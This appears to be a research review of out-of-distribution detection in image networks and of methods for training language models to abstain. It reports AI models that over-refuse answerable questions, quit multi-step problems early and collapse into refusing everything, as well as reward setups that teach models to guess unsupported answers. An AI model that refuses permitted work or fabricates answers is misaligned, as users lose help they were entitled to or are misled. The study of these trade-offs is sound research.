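In all three designs, the projector detected foreign images better than the encoder but transferred worse. With the projector used for detection and the encoder for transfer, VGG17 improved on the ordinary network by 30 points in detection and 8 in transfer. ResNet18 gained almost as much in detection but less than 2 points in transfer. ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, gained 7 points in detection and nothing meaningful in transfer. When the models were forced to answer, error on the 100 known classes rose by less than one point in each case.

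Detection was still poor. Even the best projector accepted 65% of foreign images, and it accepted 99% of the aircraft. Some acceptances may have been correct, though, because the training classes and the pets dataset both include boxers and Chihuahuas. Rejecting those dogs would withhold any correct labels the network gave them, but accepting them counts as an error in the test.

### Is collapse the cause?

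Later layers differ from earlier ones in ways besides how tightly their features cluster, so a correlation across layers can't show that tighter clustering causes better detection. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan also changed one part of the VGG17 design at a time, which gives better evidence.

| Projector design | NC1 | Detection error |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, trainable | 0.498 | 74.00% |
| Two layers, fixed (the standard design) | 0.393 | 65.10% |
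| One layer, fixed | 0.375 | 87.37% |
| Two layers, fixed, with the final classifier also fixed | 0.088 | 69.49% |

Fixing the projector's weights tightened the clusters and improved detection, as the theory predicts. But a one-layer projector with slightly tighter clusters than the standard design had a detection error 22 points higher, and the tightest clusters did not give the best detection. In the main comparison, the ordinary VGG17 also had tighter clusters than the new encoder but was worse at detection.

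Much of VGG17's improvement in transfer also depended on replacing batch normalization with group normalization. Batch normalization, which many networks use, rescales features using statistics from a whole batch of training images, while group normalization treats each image separately. Restoring batch normalization raised transfer error from 41.85% to 51.96%, worse than the ordinary network, while removing the entropy penalty raised it only to 44.56%. Group normalization did loosen the clusters, which fits the theory, but it may also help because batch statistics from the training images don't suit foreign ones.

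### Can one set of features serve both aims?

No feature set in the main comparison was best at both detection and transfer, but the comparison covered only certain networks and doesn't prove that a single set of features must fail at one of the two. For VGG17 and ResNet18, the new encoder alone beat the ordinary network on both measures, so the ordinary network had room to improve at both.

Features can also be tight and varied at once. In *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) studied networks trained without labels. In these networks, each class's features cluster tightly along the directions that separate it from other classes but stay spread out along the rest.

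Suppose the averages of two classes are 10 units apart, and each class has a variance of 1 along the line between them and 25 in each of 20 other directions. Each class's total variance is 501, about five times the squared distance between the averages. But only variance along the line can cause confusion between the classes, and its ratio to the squared distance is 1/100. A rule that picks the nearer average would mislabel at most about 4% of images, if it knew the averages exactly. The other 20 directions remain free for other tasks. Luthra and colleagues prove that when two unrelated, evenly balanced ways of dividing the images both have small ratios of this kind, the directions they use must be nearly at right angles. One set of features can therefore support many tasks, though the paper's results concern transfer, not detection.

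"Transfer" here also differs from useful extrapolation. A network trained on ImageNet-100 has no label for an iris, so however good its features are, it can't name one until someone trains a new classifier on labelled irises. High transfer error in the projector therefore means that its features have lost information a later task would need, not that the network has lost right answers it used to give. Keeping the encoder avoids that loss. The experiment did not measure accuracy on noisy images of known classes, where outlier training had done the most damage and decoupled uncertainty learning had avoided that damage.

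### When foreign images collapse too

In the three-class drawing, the fox landed between two corners, but it could also have landed on one. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that this happens when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as microscope slides of tissue. The features that distinguish slides from satellite photographs don't help to tell one tissue from another, so training suppresses them. A satellite photograph then produces much the same features as a slide, and the detector has little basis for telling them apart.

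They tested a remedy on eight such datasets, using DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels on varied images, as a "teacher". They remove from its features the directions that separate the known classes, then train a second network to predict what remains while it learns its usual labels. This makes the network's features more varied, the opposite of collapse.

A distance-based detector on a ResNet-50, set to catch 95% of images from foreign domains, wrongly flagged 25.55% of familiar images before the change and 13.94% after it. When it was set to catch 95% of images from unseen classes in the same domain, the false-alarm rate fell from 70.12% to 59.07%. Looser clusters therefore improved detection in this setting, and a model that abstains on flagged images would withhold fewer correct answers. Average accuracy on known classes also rose slightly, although it fell by 4.1 points on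 a dataset of yoga poses.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested tighter clusters directly by adding a loss that pulls each image's features towards its class average. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved, but the average AUROC for detecting foreign images fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small and comes from one small network, but it goes against the claim that tighter clusters improve detection. It also goes against the pattern in open-set recognition, where more accurate classifiers were usually better at detection. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) likewise argues that collapse helps classification but leaves networks unable to detect foreign images with simple geometric structure.

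The choice of detector may explain part of the disagreement. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 confidence scores and found that the degree of collapse helped predict which worked best. Scores based on class averages or decision boundaries did better with tight clusters, while several others did better with loose ones. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan relied on the energy score, so another score might have narrowed the gap between their projector and encoder. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that their evidence is also correlational, and that testing causation would mean training networks to controlled degrees of collapse.

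### Widely used pretrained models

The link matters less if widely used models never collapse much. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse in a ResNet-50 or in the language model BERT-Base within the standard number of training steps. Harun, Lee and colleagues found no tunnel in most of eight popular networks trained on the full ImageNet and only a weak one in two versions of ResNet-50.

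In such models, the last layer can be good for both detection and transfer. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports that most of the pretrained models it tested detected foreign images best at or near the final layer, and that switching to a single earlier layer brought little or no improvement. By contrast, *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that some hidden layers of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 did better than the output, but the best layer depended on the kind of shift.

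Fine-tuning a pretrained model can bring the conflict back. Yang, Kar and colleagues applied the same distance-based detector to DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning it on each narrow dataset. At the 95% threshold for foreign domains, the original model wrongly flagged 1.09% of familiar images and the fine-tuned model flagged 22.30%. For unseen classes within the same domain, the rate fell from 81.21% to 68.30% after fine-tuning. The original features easily separate a tissue slide from a satellite photograph but are poor at separating a known tissue from an unknown one. Fine-tuning improves the second ability but weakens the first. The ResNet-50 trained with a teacher did better than the fine-tuned DINOv2 on both tests with a single set of features, though it did far worse than the original DINOv2 on foreign domains.

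## Language models fine-tuned to say "I don't know"

A language model has no fixed list of labels, so designers who want it to abstain must first decide which questions count as unknown. They usually test the model and treat the questions it gets wrong as unknown. Fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a smaller set of examples, then teaches it to say "I don't know" to such questions. Models trained to abstain give fewer wrong answers, but they also decline many questions they could have answered. On a 2026 benchmark, two such models gave fewer than half as many right answers as before, and about nine-tenths of the loss came from questions they declined.

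### The standard recipe

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, set out the usual steps:

1. Collect questions with reliable answers, such as trivia questions, and have the model answer each one.
2. Mark a question as known if the model gets it right and unknown if it gets it wrong.
3. Keep the correct answer as the training target for each known question, and make "I don't know" the target for each unknown one.
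4. Fine-tune the model to produce these targets.

The survey by Wen and colleagues describes two early versions of this fine-tuning. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and fine-tuned it on the result. R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced in 2024, also fine-tunes a model on answers and refusals matched to what it knows. Several studies in the survey found that fine-tuning a model on facts absent from its original training makes it more likely to invent others, which is a reason not to teach it the missing answers instead.

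Over-caution is easy to measure by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. The letters in this table stand for numbers of questions.

| Original model | Tuned model is right | Tuned model is wrong | Tuned model declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | A | B | C |
| Wrong | Not counted | D | E |

The over-caution rate, C/(A + B + C), is the share of questions the original model got right that the tuned model declines. If the original model got 60 questions right, and the tuned model gets 45 of those right, gets 3 wrong, and declines 12, the over-caution rate is 12/60, or 20%. The 3 wrong answers suggest lost ability, and the tuned model may also have lost the ability to answer some of the 12 questions it declines.

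### Borderline questions get contradictory labels

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of two similar questions correctly. If step 2 uses one sampled answer per question, the two questions get opposite labels half the time. In those cases, fine-tuning teaches the model to answer one and decline the other, even though it is equally accurate on both. Lucky guesses and badly formatted answers add more wrong labels.

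One remedy is to sample ten answers to each question and keep the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. A question the model gets right half the time has about a 0.2% chance of being kept, while one it gets right 99% of the time has about a 90% chance.

An and colleagues propose a filter called GeoDe, which uses the model's internal activations instead. They record the activations at the end of each question and fit a linear classifier that predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The boundary between the two predictions is the flat surface w·x + b = 0, where x is the list of activations and w and b are learned. A question's distance from it is

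|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Close to the boundary, the classifier does little better than chance, with an AUROC below 0.6. GeoDe therefore discards the 75% of questions nearest the boundary and fine-tunes the model on the rest. It trains the model to give the correct answer to questions on one side of the boundary and to say "I don't know" to those on the other.

The results support the explanation. Training Qwen3-8B on the farthest quarter of questions gave a reliability score, which combines performance on known and unknown questions, of 77.6 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Training on the nearest quarter gave 73.2. R-Tuning without a filter scored 75.0, and the ten-answer filter scored 76.2, so simple repeated sampling achieved almost half of GeoDe's gain over unfiltered R-Tuning.

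The table below compares GeoDe with R-Tuning and with an untuned Llama 3 model prompted to abstain when unsure. Fine-tuning used only TriviaQA, so the other three tests measure performance on questions from different sources. The "known" score is high when the model still answers the questions it used to get right and makes few errors. The "unknown" score is high when the model declines to answer the questions it used to get wrong and declines few others.

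| Test | Known: prompt only | Known: R-Tuning | Known: GeoDe | Unknown: prompt only | Unknown: R-Tuning | Unknown: GeoDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.7 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 35.3 | 71.6 | 73.7 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 61.4 | 47.0 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 83.3 | 69.9 | 81.9 | 5.6 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 14.6 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 64.0 | 96.1 | 94.8 |

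R-Tuning barely changed the "known" score on TriviaQA but lowered it by 14 points on search queries and 13 on science questions. As with image classifiers trained on outliers, testing only on familiar data would have missed most of the drop. GeoDe recovered about half of the drop on search queries and nearly all of it on science questions. But with Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning raised the score on science questions from 81.8 to 86.5.

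A model can have a higher reliability score without being more useful. In another test, An and colleagues gave Llama 3 passages that contained the answers. The original model got 71.2% of questions right and 28.8% wrong. After training with one version of GeoDe, it got 55.8% right, 9.2% wrong and declined the rest. A simpler method, which takes its labels from the linear classifier but discards no questions, gave 67.3% right and 13.0% wrong. GeoDe had the higher reliability score, 69.3 against 61.0, but it is the more useful of the two only when the error penalty λ is above about 3.

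The mix of training examples also affects how cautious the model becomes. When the researchers kept the training set at 20,000 questions but raised the share of known ones, the model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The mix therefore works somewhat like a confidence threshold, except that changing it requires retraining. An and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning cannot eliminate both over-abstention and wrong answers.

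### DeclineCraft: what the refusals cost

These scores count refusals and errors together, so we can't tell how much of a drop comes from each. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) reports enough detail to separate them. Its benchmark has 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models can use their own knowledge and five passages retrieved from the game's wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025. The passages and other wiki pages from that date support answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about features documented only later.

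One question describes a player on horseback and asks how much protection copper horse armor gives. The right answer is 4 points, but this armor entered the wiki in July 2025. The older pages cover leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, which is closely related but doesn't answer the question. One model correctly replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. Another said that the item did not exist and therefore gave 0 points of protection. The benchmark counts that as a failure because the older pages couldn't show whether the armor had been added since.

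Thakur and colleagues tested 27 ordinary models and three that other researchers had trained to abstain. Trust-Align 3B and 7B learned to abstain through preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two responses. The table compares them with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. The accuracy score gives half credit for partly correct answers and none for refusals.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on all answerable questions | Accuracy on attempted questions |
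|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B | 35.7% | About 98% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Original 7B | 57.0% | About 96% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

Accuracy on all answerable questions fell by more than half, but accuracy on attempted questions barely changed, which suggests that the drop came mostly from withheld answers. The original 3B model correctly answered 43.2% of the 395 questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, or about 171. Losing those answers lowers accuracy over all 700 questions by 24.4 percentage points, about nine-tenths of the total 26.4-point drop. For the 7B model, refusals account for 30.0 of the 33.4 points.

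The remaining 2 to 3 points come from questions the tuned models still answered. These were easier than average, which is why accuracy on attempted questions looks stable. The figures imply that the original models scored about 57% and 65% on the same questions, compared with 52% and 57% after tuning. The drop could be a small loss of ability, or the tuned models may have relied too heavily on the passages. They might also have lost ability on the questions they declined to answer, which only a forced-answer test would reveal.

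The tuned models were also poor at choosing which answerable questions to decline. The original 3B model answered 43% of the declined questions correctly and about 57% of the rest, so the declined ones were only modestly harder. Counting only answerable questions, declining these is worthwhile if an error loses more than about 0.8 points. But if an error loses more than about 1.1 points, Trust-Align 3B's remaining answers are not worth giving either. The main argument for the training is therefore that it prevented many unsupported replies to unanswerable questions.

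Thakur and colleagues caution that these models were built for a different setting. Trust-Align models were trained to answer only when the retrieved passages state the answer, whereas DeclineCraft also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge. The comparison therefore measures how well the method transfers to a new setting rather than how well it works in its original one. But this difference explains only a small part of the over-caution, because the search retrieved the source passage for 91% of the answerable questions. Of the 395 questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, at least about 330 came with the passage they were based on.

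Instructions alone can have a similar effect. Ordinary models told to answer only from a single retrieved passage declined 93% to 99% of unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of answerable ones. When allowed to use their own knowledge, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable questions. Many of the extra refusals followed the instruction correctly, because the retrieved passage was the right one for only 46% of answerable questions.

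The third model, Abstain-R1 3B, learned to abstain through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. It declined 87.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of answerable ones. Much of this abstention came from its special prompt, since the original model with the same prompt declined 75.7% and attempted 75.9%. The training itself increased correct refusals by 12 percentage points and reduced attempts by about 3, a much better tradeoff than Trust-Align's.

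None of the three tuned models clearly beat the ordinary models that best combined caution with helpfulness. Gemma 4 31B, for example, declined 83.3% of unanswerable questions while attempting 95.7% of answerable ones. It is far larger than the tuned models, so its results do not show what a 3B model could achieve. However, while larger models answered more accurately, size was not significantly associated with recognizing missing knowledge.

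Across 40 combinations of model and settings, retrieving passages raised both average correct abstention, from 17.1% to 56.4%, and the share of answerable questions attempted, from 90.6% to 97.3%. Letting the models request further passages, however, lowered correct abstention to 46.4% and raised accuracy by less than one point. In one case, a model correctly declined a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, then found a page about the older Magma Cube and treated the two as the same.

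Other evidence suggests the method of fine-tuning affects how much ability a model loses. The study Wen and colleagues cite on full fine-tuning also found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, reduced both forgetting and excessive refusals. Preference optimization can also reduce over-abstention after ordinary fine-tuning, but Trust-Align shows that it can cause over-abstention too.

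### Does abstention itself generalize?

A model that has learned to abstain on trivia should also abstain on medical or legal questions it can't answer. Wen and colleagues report disagreement over whether this happens. R-Tuning argues that abstention is a general skill that carries over between tasks, while another study found that it transferred poorly across subjects and models.

An and colleagues found that abstention transferred considerably to other kinds of questions. After R-Tuning on trivia, Llama 3 declined 98% of questions about invented entities and 92% of questions with false premises. Qwen3-8B declined 78% and 68%, respectively. But Llama also became worse at answering search queries it used to get right, so some of its success on unanswerable questions may reflect a general reluctance to answer.

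Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, tested how refusal transfers between topics with a benchmark called SELECT. They made models refuse a harmless topic, such as rivers, then asked about narrower topics, such as the Nile, and related topics the models should still discuss, such as oceans. Most methods produced refusal rates above 80% on the chosen topic, but the rates fell by an average of 19% on narrower topics.

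That average covers prompting, direct changes to the model's activations, and fine-tuning. With ordinary fine-tuning, the fall was only 7%, but the training examples included questions about narrower topics, so this is a weak test of transfer. The fine-tuned models also refused about 31% of questions about broader or neighboring topics. When the forbidden topic combined two ideas, such as bodies of water in England, they refused more than half of the questions they should have answered.

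SELECT measures whether a model can recognize a forbidden topic, not whether it can recognize missing knowledge. A model may know where the Nile is even when it is supposed to refuse the question. The benchmark is still useful here because it shows that refusal can fail to extend to some of the intended questions while spreading to nearby ones that the model should answer.

Refusal can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to decline unanswerable questions. Only half of the training prompts told it to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without this instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. It seems to have learned to follow the instruction rather than to abstain whenever it lacked an answer.

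The result comes from reinforcement learning, so it may not apply to the standard recipe. In the same paper's main experiments, refusal did spread beyond its training conditions, and models trained to decline short questions also declined 20% to 30% of requests on a difficult test of longer factual writing. For practical use, Wang and colleagues recommend putting the permission to abstain in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

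### Familiar names and unknown answers

Research on how language models work internally may explain these uneven results. In 2025, Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had a "can't answer" circuit that was active by default, and that familiar names switched it off. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) also studied how models recognize the people and things in a question. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that models can invent answers when this recognition misfires.

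Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that decide between answering and abstaining. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word or word fragment a logit, or raw score. The researchers defined a margin:

Δ = (highest logit that would begin an answer) − (highest logit that would begin an abstention).

A positive margin favors answering and a negative one favors abstaining. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models therefore had some information about which questions they couldn't answer, but the margin still favored answering 27% of the unanswerable ones.

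The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component to find the ones responsible. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while a second pressure pushed every gate open or closed. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted this pressure, about 5% of a typical model. Components that promote answering were concentrated in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining came later. On many unanswerable questions, the later components reduced the margin too little to make it negative.

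Strengthening the later components up to threefold lowered the rate of unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised the rate of unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%, the same trade-off that a stricter threshold would produce. A small separate network that used the circuit's activity to decide whether to answer did better. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and cut the rate of unnecessary abstentions to 12.7%, which shows that many of them were avoidable. The language model was unchanged, so it lost no ability. The separate network needed labelled examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, but it also improved decisions on two datasets it wasn't trained on.

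Together, these findings suggest that questions about familiar names should be especially risky when the model hasn't learned the answer. "What did Marie Curie eat on May 4, 1903?" contains a name that any model recognizes, which could switch off the default refusal. The signal that the fact is missing might then arrive too late or be too weak. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this directly, since they studied questions that have no answer rather than questions with answers the model hasn't learned.

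Behavioral tests suggest the same thing. Each DeclineCraft question begins with a short scene from the older part of the game. When Thakur and colleagues removed these scenes, correct abstention rose for all ten models tested, from 50.9% to 57.4% on average. The familiar scenes may have encouraged the models to answer, but removing them also changed which passages the search retrieved.

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", made by recombining parts of real ones. Six widely used models wrongly treated them as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether they existed, but gave unsupported answers 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. Models can thus invent an answer when a question assumes a name is real, even if they would have doubted the name when asked about it directly. Some of the models that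 abstained most on invented names also abstained more on real ones.

A model that relies on familiarity could also refuse questions it could answer correctly. For example, even if a model has never seen the name of a newly discovered beetle, it can infer that the beetle has six legs, because all beetles do, but it won't answer if the unfamiliar name triggers a refusal. The standard recipe could strengthen this reliance if most of the unknown questions in its training set contain obscure names and most of the known ones contain famous names. Adding questions that pair famous names with unknown facts, and obscure names with answers the model can infer, would reduce how much training rewards relying on familiarity.

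## Reinforcement learning that penalizes wrong answers

The fine-tuning recipe gives a model a fixed target for each question. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scoring rule therefore determines whether abstaining earns a better score than guessing. On competition mathematics, a modest penalty for errors cut one model's wrong answers by nearly half and its right answers by about one in a hundred. Larger penalties reduced right answers far more, and in several experiments the model learned to decline every question.

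### Why rewarding only right answers teaches guessing

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This sets the error penalty λ to 0, so a guess can gain points but never lose any.

Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several responses to the same question and gives each one an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

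Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose eight responses include one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. Under the usual reward, the right answer has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong answer or abstention has one of −0.38. If none of the eight is right, every reward is 0 and nothing changes. This reward therefore sometimes discourages abstaining and never encourages it. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a two-valued reward soon reduced a Llama model's abstention rate to nearly zero.

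Stating a penalty in the prompt does little to reverse this. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, none of the 11 models abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, even with a penalty of 100 points per error. Some models abstained more on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how much caution ordinary reinforcement learning removes. They started with about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable by deleting a necessary fact, making one vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or removing the question. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the solver must find it from the average of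 the rest. The problem doesn't say where the list starts, so many answers fit. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Ordinary training reduced refusals in all four models tested. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. After training on this mixture, the model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school mathematics and stayed at 72% on a harder test. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, barely learned to refuse until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%.

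When half of the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell only slightly for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The reward helps explain why the mixture matters. Refusing an answerable problem earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a share m of the problems is unanswerable, and the model can't tell which ones. Refusing then earns m on average, and answering earns (1 − m) × p, where p is the chance of solving an answerable problem. Refusing pays whenever

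p < m / (1 − m).

At 10%, the model should refuse problems that it has less than an 11% chance of solving. At 50%, it should refuse any problem it isn't certain to solve. Real models can partly tell the two kinds apart, which reduces the effect.

Shi and colleagues did not force the models to answer, so the fall in accuracy could come from withheld answers or from lost ability. The half-and-half mixture also gave the models half as many solvable problems to practise on. About 13% of o3-mini's rewrites failed a manual check, so training may sometimes have rewarded the models for refusing problems that had an answer.

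### What each penalty costs

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li use only answerable questions and penalize errors instead. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the scoring behind Chow's rule as the reward, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. For each value of λ, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested it on 2,538 other problems, with 16 attempts at each.

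The last three columns of the table give the results as numbers of problems. The final column counts the problems that each model usually declined but the λ = 0 model would have solved.

| λ | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right answers lost | Errors avoided | Declined problems that the λ = 0 model solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 11.44% | 0.08% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.25% | 6.13% | 22 | 132 | 52 |
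| 2 | 85.78% | 6.05% | 8.16% | 69 | 137 | 83 |
| 5 | 81.81% | 5.23% | 12.96% | 169 | 158 | 176 |
| 10 | 62.85% | 2.75% | 34.39% | 650 | 221 | 660 |

The smallest penalty gave most of the benefit. At λ = 1, the model lost one right answer for every six errors it avoided. Better formatting accounted for about a quarter of the avoided errors, since unreadable answers count as wrong and their share fell from 1.59% to 0.21%. Raising λ from 1 to 10 avoided only 89 more errors and lost another 628 right answers, about seven for each error avoided.

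The λ = 1 model is therefore the better of those two unless the penalty for an error is more than about 7 points. At a penalty of 5, it scores slightly higher than the λ = 5 model, with 56.4 points per 100 problems against 55.7. Training with a higher penalty made the models more cautious, but it did not reliably improve their scores at that penalty.

A single model given the penalty in its prompt would be more convenient than five separate models. But when the researchers trained one, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models.

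### Withheld answers or unfinished ones?

The λ = 10 model solved 650 fewer problems than the λ = 0 model, and it declined about 660 that the λ = 0 model solved. Abstentions therefore account for the whole drop, and the λ = 10 model did as well as the λ = 0 model on the problems it answered. At λ = 1, abstentions account for more than the whole drop, because the model gained about 30 right answers on the problems it answered, roughly what its better formatting would provide. Neither model showed any sign of lost ability on the problems it answered, but the researchers did not make them answer the ones they declined.

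At low penalties, the models mostly declined problems they would probably have gotten wrong. The λ = 0 model solves 88.5% of all the problems but only 33.6% of those that the λ = 1 model declined. It solves 75.2% of those that the λ = 10 model declined. Declining these still makes sense at λ = 10, where answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 0.91, but a model that could better tell which ones it would get right could have kept many of the correct answers.

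On a problem that takes many steps, a model may also abstain before it reaches an answer. On one logic puzzle, the λ = 10 model followed the same reasoning as the λ = 0 model but abstained one step before the solution. The researchers examined 44 abstentions on such puzzles and found that in 59% of them the model's output mentioned time or effort, with phrases like "This is taking too long". One drawback of a high penalty is that the model stops searching early.

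### How training can collapse into refusing everything

Those puzzles concern an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model reads statements by five to seven inhabitants and must work out which are knights and which are knaves. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 84% of the time with λ = 0. With λ = 1, it was right on 95% of the puzzles it answered, and it declined to answer about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones.

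At λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell back to 10% by step 300. The model still declined more than 95% of the hard puzzles, and over 99% of the answers it gave were right. Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the model was adjusting when to answer rather than losing ability. That is plausible, but the model could also have lost ability and relearned it during those 220 steps.

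At λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle and never recovered. This was a training failure, because always abstaining scores 0, while the λ = 10 model averages 0.56 points per puzzle even with a 20-point penalty for each error.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" and trace it to the way GRPO compares responses. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If a group has six wrong answers at −1 and two abstentions at 0, each abstention has an advantage of 1.73. Lowering the reward for abstaining to −0.9 leaves that advantage unchanged, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Such groups outnumbered the other kinds that affect abstention, so they pushed the model towards abstaining before it had learned to answer. Once every response is an abstention, all rewards are equal and learning stops. *Abstention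 as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this collapse mathematically.

In an extreme case, *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.05, so answering had a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the chance of being right was above 5%. The model nevertheless learned to refuse 99.9% of questions and got none right. Training it first on 5,000 example searches prevented this, even with larger rewards for refusing.

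Rewarding abstention can also fail to teach a model to abstain. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter Granite model on mathematics with a reward for abstaining. Before training, the model said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reward, and it never learned to abstain. On medical multiple-choice questions, with the same reward of 0 for abstaining, Granite abstained on 78% of questions and a larger Qwen model on 16%. The tests had only about 100 questions, but a difference this large suggests that the reward alone doesn't determine how cautious a model becomes.

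### Learning to answer before learning to abstain

KARL's remedy is to train in two stages, with a reward that depends on the group of responses sampled for each question. If at least one response is right, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage, half of the questions use this rule and half use the ordinary reward, under which a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect. The model can then learn to answer more questions without forgetting how to abstain. The second stage applies KARL's rule to every question, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

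Both parts of the first stage matter. When that stage used only the ordinary reward, the model stopped abstaining entirely, and the second stage could not restore abstention because there was none left to reward.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All training used Natural Questions, a set of search queries. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ARC contains multiple-choice science questions. The remaining responses were abstentions.

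| Method | Search queries: right | Wrong | Biomedical: right | Wrong | Science: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 81.7% | 18.0% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 27.9% | 6.5% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Two-valued reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 34.0% | 82.4% | 17.6% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 71.9% | 10.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 80.0% | 10.9% |

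Gao and colleagues' claim that KARL reduces errors without sacrificing accuracy holds on search queries when KARL is compared with the untrained model. But training with the two-valued reward raised accuracy to 56.3%, which is 13.6 points higher than KARL's. KARL makes 27 fewer errors per 100 questions than the model trained with that reward, so it scores better overall if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses more than half a point.

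KARL makes a model answer more often than the three-valued reward does. On search queries, the model gives 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100, so it scores higher only if a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points for every point a right answer earns. The model answers more often because KARL penalizes abstaining whenever at least one of eight attempts is right. If the model has a 20% chance of being right on each attempt, that happens 83% of the time.

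### Adjusting the reward to the question

TruthRL uses the same three-valued reward as Reinforced Hesitation, with λ = 1. In the earlier example of a group with one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, this reward gives each abstention an advantage of 0.71 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.71.

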